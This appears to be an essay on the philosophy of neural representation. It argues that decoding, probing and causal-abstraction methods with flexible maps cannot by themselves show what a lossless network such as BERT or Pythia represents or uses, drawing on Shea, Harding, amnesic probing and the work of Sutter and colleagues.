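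Each input to the toy network starts with a probability of ¼. Finding the ReLU layer in state 0 raises the probabilities of −2 and −1 to ½ and lowers the other two to zero, so the list is +1, +1, −∞ and −∞. The amount of information in the signal is the average of these entries weighted by the new probabilities, which is 1 bit. States 1 and 2 each carry 2 bits. State 0 occurs half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, so the average over all three is 1.5 bits, which is the layer's mutual information with the input. Skyrms's measure is thus the quantity the information-only criterion uses, calculated one signal at a time.

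On this account, each state of a lossless layer has the same content as the corresponding state of any other lossless layer. In the 3x + 1 layer, the content of state 7 is +2 bits for input 2 and −∞ for every other input. A state's content also includes information about correlated properties. A question mark raises the probability that a customer wrote the message from 0.5 to 0.9 (+0.85 bits) and lowers the probability that a member of staff wrote it from 0.5 to 0.1 (−2.32 bits).

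Skyrms already accepts the conclusion of the triviality argument, because he thinks the world is full of information. He thinks living things are special because evolution and learning shape how they send and use it. Much of his book is about how a sender and a receiver can come to share a code because both do better when the receiver's action fits the circumstances. Isaac (2018) later developed a similar theory, in which a list of log ratios captures the complete significance of a signal.

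However, the list does not single out one property as the one a layer represents. It includes both plurality and properties that merely correlate with it, with a number for each. This is not enough to explain why a network made a mistake.

### Shea and the explanation of success

Nicholas Shea also begins with correlations and accepts that there are a great many of them. According to Harding's summary of Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a correlation contributes to content only if it helps explain how the system performs a task function. A task function is something the system does robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised. The correlation must explain the performance directly, not through its link to another correlation that does the explaining.

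Shea uses the example of ALCOVE, a small neural network from 1992 that learns to sort objects into two categories. Its input units respond to features such as size and brightness, each middle unit responds most to one particular object, and the output units respond to the categories. When a middle unit is active, this raises the probability that certain features are present, that the object is the one the unit responds to most, that it belongs to category A, and that it will end up in box A. The unit's activity correlates with all of these, but Shea argues that the unit represents the particular object, because the network works by using features to identify the object and then assigning that object to a category. Saying that the middle unit already represents the category would leave out a step in this explanation.

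He also proposes a practical test: ask which correlation would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger and most harm it if it were weaker. For ALCOVE's middle layer, the test does not decide between the object and its category. Confusing two objects in category A does no harm, so strengthening either correlation would help equally. To choose between them, Shea has to return to the explanation of how the network works.

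Shea's theory gives different results for layers that carry the same information. An untrained transformer has no task function, so its states represent nothing, even if they are lossless and probes do well on them. If two trained networks have the same states at some layer but only one relies on plurality to choose its verbs, the layer represents plurality only in that network. But random weights do not rule out representation. Wieting and Kiela trained a classifier on the states of random sentence encoders, and the complete system learned tasks such as judging film reviews. If a correlation in the random states helps explain that success, Shea's conditions could be met.

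A defender of the information-only criterion who responds this way gives up much of the criterion. Mutual information now supplies only the list of candidates, and choosing between them depends on what the system has learned to do and how it does it. Harding notes that even what the system has learned to do can be unclear for language models, because they usually go through several stages of training with different goals. BERT, for example, first learned to predict missing words, and researchers may later have tuned it to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

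Finding out how the system works is usually harder. ALCOVE has one hidden layer whose units have clear roles, while a large language model has dozens of layers and no agreed description of the steps it follows. Philosophers also disagree about whether such explanations are objective. According to Shea, Frances Egan argues that his account contains a pragmatic element he has not recognised, and that it leaves content with nothing to explain. Shea holds that content depends on causal explanations, which he takes to be objective. He argues that if they depended on our interests, so would explanations throughout science.

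### Whom the objection defeats

Most of these philosophers would agree with premise 4 of the triviality argument, that a criterion every layer passes cannot single out representations. Dretske requires learning and the deletion of information, Shea requires a function, and Eliasmith (2005) adds the neural decoders that determine how the brain next transforms a state. None of them relies on statistical dependence alone, so showing that information is everywhere does not refute them.

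Artiga and Sebastián distinguish the question of why a state represents vertical lines and not circles from the question of why it represents anything at all. Theories based on the strongest link address only the first question. Artiga and Sebastián argue that information cannot explain why a state represents anything at all, because anything with causes and effects carries information about them, and we do not want to call all such things representations.

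Usher's theory comes closest to being open to the objection from lossless layers. Some philosophers explain misrepresentation by appealing to teleofunctions, the functions a state has because of evolution or learning. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that this is unnecessary and offers an alternative based on statistical relations and on how well a system categorises things. Usher proposed the statistical conditions as an account of what concepts refer to, which assumes that we already know which states are concepts. If they were offered as a complete theory, the tie between lossless layers would be a serious objection, because the conditions could not distinguish a trained layer from an untrained one.

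A defender of the bare criterion could still accept that every lossless layer represents every property the input determines. This is consistent, but it makes the word "represents" much less useful. The invented explanation discussed earlier was that BERT misjudged a sentence because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The sentence determines that "waltzes" is a noun, so if BERT's layers are lossless, each layer carries that information even when BERT makes the mistake. Under the bare criterion, every layer would then represent the word correctly, and we could reject the explanation without examining the network.

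The argument therefore does most damage to the habit of decoding a property from a state and concluding that the state represents it.

### The retina and the decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues argue that the decoder's dictum, which treats successful decoding as strong evidence of representation, is false. The retina presents the same difficulty as a lossless layer. They quote the neuroscientist David Cox, who points out that the retina's output cells already contain all the information the visual system can act on, and that later processing can only lose some of it. So when researchers decode an object's category from the visual cortex, that information was already in the retina, and the cortex has at most changed its format.

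The dictum is about evidence, so it would not be false by definition even if the correlation were very common. But evidence for a hypothesis must be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a layer represents plurality. If probes succeed on all layers that represent it and on 95% of layers that don't, a successful probe raises that chance only to 51%.

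Supporters of the dictum reply that they use linear classifiers, which are not powerful enough to extract everything. A neuron can roughly compute a weighted sum of the signals it receives, so if a linear classifier can extract a property, a single neuron could read it out in one step. On this view, the retina contains information about an object's category only implicitly, while a later region makes it explicit. The reply is stronger for artificial networks, because each unit in the next layer usually begins by computing a weighted sum.

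Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear classifiers are still "informationally greedy": they use any difference between patterns, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where neurons that respond most to lines at similar angles form columns. Classifiers can use brain scans to identify the angle of the lines a person is looking at. But the columns are only about 2 millimetres wide in humans, and each point in a typical scan covers a cube more than 2 millimetres across, so the classifiers cannot be detecting the columns directly. They may instead rely on an uneven sampling of columns, on large-scale biases in how V1 maps the visual field, or on activity caused by the edges of the image. The conclusion that V1 represents angles is correct, but the classifiers' success may depend on differences that the brain does not use.

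Comparing brain regions does not solve the problem. Most neurons in the region V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. But Seymour and colleagues, whom Ritchie and colleagues cite, reported a classification accuracy of 86% in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. Failure to decode can also mislead. Dubois and colleagues could not decode face identity from scans of certain brain regions in monkeys, although single-neuron recordings show that those regions represent it strongly. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* adds a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Successful decoding therefore does not show that the brain encodes things in the same form the researcher uses to describe them.

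Some of these problems come from brain scanning and do not carry over to artificial networks. Researchers can record every activation exactly, and they know which weighted sum a linear probe computes. They still do not know whether any later unit computes a similar sum or, if one does, whether that sum affects the output.

Another reply is to connect decoding with behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked people to tell shapes apart while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In the lateral occipital cortex, the researchers could decode the shape category when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. In earlier visual areas, decoding did not differ between correct and incorrect answers. This suggests that only the lateral occipital cortex held the information in a form that guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider this better evidence, but still insufficient.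 For instance, activity in V1 can predict whether people see a visual illusion because it influences later regions, even if V1 itself does not represent what they report.

Ritchie and colleagues recommend using a psychological model to predict behaviour from the arrangement of the brain's states. A linear classifier separates these states with a boundary, and a standard model of decision-making implies that people should respond faster to images whose states lie far from that boundary. Carlson and Ritchie found this pattern in two studies of how people categorise objects. The pattern is stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy alone, because the classifier was not trained on reaction times. But Ritchie and colleagues say that such results do not yet establish what the brain represents, because a distance can predict reaction times without causing them.

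## Adding causal use to information

Decoding alone cannot show whether the rest of a network relies on the information in a state. Harding therefore makes use part of her account of representation. On that account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
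3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for different theories of representation, including Shea's, not as a complete definition. A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion, even on an untrained network, so whether a network represents something depends mostly on the other two.

### Removing information and watching the output

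Suppose BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly assigns "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher suspects that BERT uses information about which nouns are singular. Harding's test is to reduce this information in the state without changing anything else in it, then check whether BERT's performance drops.

To say that one particular state carries less information, Harding looks at how uncertain a decoder's prediction is. If a probe first gives "singular" a probability of 95%, its prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits. If the probability falls to 60% after the change, the entropy rises to 0.97 bits. Because nobody knows exactly how the downstream system reads the state, Harding requires the uncertainty to rise for every plausible decoder:

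H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every successful decoder g in the plausible set,

where h is the original state and a(h) the changed one. Leaving everything else alone means that plausible decoders for other properties still make roughly the same predictions. Without this condition, the change might also scramble the information about which noun the verb belongs to. BERT's mistake would then say little about whether it uses the number of the nouns.

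To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the state so that the decoders' predictions move towards the correct label. In the "waltzes" example, the researcher changes it until plausible decoders classify the word as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word. The information-only criterion could never give this result for a lossless layer.

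Both tests depend on which decoders count as plausible. Harding suggests matching them to the downstream system, for example by allowing only linear decoders if that system is linear, and preferring the simplest ones that succeed. She leaves a full answer as an open problem. Some limit is essential. If every mathematically possible decoder counted, then for any changed state the researcher produced, some decoder that does well on ordinary states would also give a confident answer. No change would then raise the uncertainty for every decoder, so none would count as removing the information, and nobody could show that any network uses any information.

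### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already run an experiment close to Harding's test of use. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final states, then removed the directions that the classifier relied on. They repeated this on what remained until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered states to BERT's last stage, which predicts words.

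Removing directions can do damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's states have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. This figure is high because BERT could see the word it had to predict in this version of the experiment.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
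|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the boundaries of phrases well above the guessing rate, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered the word-prediction score by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. The removal test therefore distinguishes two properties that probes can decode from the same states. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (0.085, where 1 would be perfect agreement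 in rank). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase-boundary result shows that decodable information need not matter to the output.

The result for dependency labels is much weaker. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the state, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the missing labels back and retrained the last stage. This restored word prediction for most properties, but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the procedure must have removed other things too.

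Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words to be predicted hidden, as they usually are in BERT's training. Accuracy was about 57% before any information was removed. Removing information about the ends of phrases now lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may use this information slightly when predicting a hidden word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may use phrase boundaries, which a test on the final layer would miss.

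Harding identifies two ways the method falls short of her test. First, it removes only what linear probes can find, and its inventors had shown that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property afterwards. If the downstream system decodes the property nonlinearly, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the system does not use it. Only a short stage follows BERT's final layer, so linear decoders are more plausible there than near the start of a deep network. Second, the removed directions may overlap with those that encode other properties, so performance could drop because information about those properties was lost.

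### Matching a network to an algorithm

Amnesic probing tests one property at a time, while causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. An algorithm in this sense is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the network's states can be translated into values of those variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

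Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study this approach with a task about matching items. The network receives four items and has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. An interchange intervention tests it as follows:

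1. Run the network on a base input, such as (A, A, B, C). The left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the correct answer is "false".
2. Run it on a source input, such as (D, E, F, F), in which the left pair does not match.
3. Take the part of the source state that supposedly encodes whether the left pair matches, and put it in place of the same part of the base state.
4. Let the network finish. The algorithm now has "no match" for both pairs, so the network should answer "true".

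Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The swap must involve only part of the layer, because if a researcher replaced a full layer through which all information must pass, the network would give its answer for the source input, whichever properties it used. The variable may not sit in a few separate units, so an alignment map, φ, turns the state into a new list of numbers in which the variable has its own positions. The map must be reversible because the researcher applies φ to both states, swaps the numbers in those positions, and then applies the inverse of φ to return to an ordinary state.

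Researchers choose a kind of map and train it so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers, while keeping the network fixed. The simplest choice is to use no map, which assumes that single units encode the variables. A linear map, which rotates or reflects the state, assumes that each variable has its own directions. Sutter and colleagues also used nonlinear maps built as RevNets, the reversible networks described earlier.

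### Why unrestricted maps always succeed

The central theorem in the paper says that if φ can be any reversible map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. Every layer is injective.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
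4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use only values which some input, or some earlier swap, can produce.

In the proof, the map performs all the difficult computation. It recodes each state as a list in which every place identifies the whole state. Suppose the base input leads to state 17 and the source input leads to state 42. With two places, the base state becomes (17, 17) and the source state becomes (42, 42). The first place stands for the variable "the left pair matches", and the second is spare.

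Swapping the first place gives (42, 17), which no input produces by itself. The inverse map has to turn this pair into some state of the network, which can be chosen freely. Because 42 and 17 identify both inputs, they determine what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The proof maps (42, 17) to an unused state from which the network gives that answer. Such a state always exists because uncountably many states lead to each answer, while the inputs and swaps use only countably many.

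The map has in effect carried out the algorithm, so the network contributes little to this result beyond supplying states for each answer. The result requires injectivity, which ensures that each state corresponds to only one input. If a layer gave the same state to an input with a matching left pair and an input without one, no map could recover the variable. Injectivity therefore makes this causal test too easy to pass, as it does the information-only criterion.

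According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), a reversible change of variables preserves exact causal agreement, as it does mutual information. The paper adds that such agreement does not show where the network represents each variable. Showing this requires a separate block of the network's variables for each represented variable. The theorem meets this requirement too, but only after φ has recoded the layer.

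### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on a small network with three layers of 16 units and tested them on new examples of the matching task. For the algorithm that checks both pairs, linear maps did well in the early layers of the trained network but much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate at every layer. Whether a researcher concludes that the third layer contains the variables in a usable form can therefore depend on the kind of map used.

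They then tried the same algorithm on a network with random weights. The most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

Some of the maps that must exist under the theorem were hard to learn. For an algorithm that copies the first item and does all the comparisons later, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even on the trained network. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, a nonlinear map exceeded 99% accuracy on those 1,000, apparently by memorising them. The network did seem close to lossless, as they found no two inputs with the same state in samples of 1.28 million.

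The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In indirect object identification, a model reads a text such as "Ann and Bob were in the kitchen. Bob gave the bread to" and has to continue with "Ann". The algorithm being tested has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

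With nonlinear maps, alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage, including before training. The two smallest models never learned the task. Their alignment was perfect before training and somewhat lower afterwards, possibly because training had made their states point in more similar directions.

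These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Even without interventions, an untrained network's outputs differ from those of any algorithm that solves the task, so no such algorithm can be a full abstraction of it. Accuracy can still be high because it is measured on runs in which the network's state passes through the map, and the map can learn to correct the answer. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the map may have learned the task.

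A defender of causal abstraction can therefore exclude untrained networks by first checking that a network solves the task. This check concerns only the network's answers, so it requires no theory of representation, but it also doesn't help us choose between algorithms. If a network solves the task and meets the other assumptions, the theorem implies that it can be aligned with every algorithm for that task, including ones that work in quite different ways.

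### Which maps to allow

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that networks encode variables in directions, planes or other flat subspaces, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. The Pythia results offer some support for it, because the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own performance improved. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the hypothesis, but that they cannot formally justify it.

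Whether the hypothesis is true is an empirical question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store them in a clearly nonlinear way. However, it reports no known case of a causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this is compatible with linear maps because a linear map can isolate the plane that contains the circle.

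Linear maps can also produce false evidence of causation. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

An invented case with two units shows how this can happen. Let g be −1 or 1 for the subject's gender, and let n be −1 for a singular verb and 1 for a plural one. The network chooses the verb from n alone and ignores g. A researcher uses the reversible linear map

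φ(g, n) = (g, n − 5g)

and swaps only the first number, which is the gender. If the base state is (−1, −1), the map gives (−1, 4). Swapping in a gender of 1 gives (1, 4), and the inverse map returns g = 1 and n = 4 + 5 = 9. The verb changes from singular to plural, although the network never used gender. The map itself has created the connection.

A rotation could not do this here. If the two sentences agree in number, swapping one rotated coordinate can add at most 1 to n, which moves it from −1 to 0. But if g took the values −10 and 10, a rotation could add 10 and change the verb. Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes false connections harder to produce but does not rule them out. However, *Parasite Features* found that rotations miss meaningful representations in tasks that need more flexible maps.

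*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts its definition of a representation differently, by requiring linear maps to and from the network's states that never lengthen a vector. The map in the invented case would fail, because it turns (1, 0) into (1, −5), which is about five times as long. The limit also prevents a map from magnifying tiny differences between states. In an earlier example, such magnification allowed a single unit to carry a whole input. Using this limit means assuming that a network encodes what matters in differences that are already large.

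Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general code for which name was repeated. This test assumes that the network uses the same code for all the inputs. A network that handled common and rare names by different methods could fail the test even if it used the variable in both cases.

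Ordinary held-out examples are too weak a test, because the maps for untrained networks did well on new examples that resembled the maps' training data. Testing on new names is better, but it separates real from spurious alignments only if maps for networks that have learned the task can pass.

A researcher could also prefer simple maps and report how much complexity each level of accuracy requires. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. Training therefore reduced the complexity needed, although an eight-layer map showed no difference. This approach treats alignment as a matter of degree and assumes that simpler maps are closer to how the network uses its own states. The result depends on how one measures complexity and how much one allows. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled the same dispute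 about probes.

### Tying the decoder to the network

Harding's framework suggests choosing decoders that resemble the ones the downstream system could have. This is stricter than a general preference for simplicity. A complicated decoder may be plausible if many layers follow the state, but not if only one does. Harding suggests measuring the effect of a change on each later layer in turn, partly because a single layer allows far fewer plausible decoders than a long series of layers.

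Her condition about leaving other properties alone would also rule out many of the alignments in the theorem. In the proof, a swap can produce any state that yields the right answer, including one from which probes would read the wrong names or a nonsensical sentence structure. A researcher who checked those properties would reject the swap. But the check covers only the properties the researcher thinks of, and it relies on the same judgement about which decoders are plausible.

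A test of causal use can therefore distinguish the properties a network uses from those it merely encodes only if researchers choose the decoder for reasons other than the test's success. Amnesic probing did this by choosing linear classifiers and random controls in advance, and it could then distinguish parts of speech from phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer. If researchers instead search through flexible maps until the interventions work, a lossless network can appear to implement almost any algorithm, and the triviality argument applies to use as well as to information. A claim that a network uses a property needs separate evidence that its later layers read the state the way the chosen map does.
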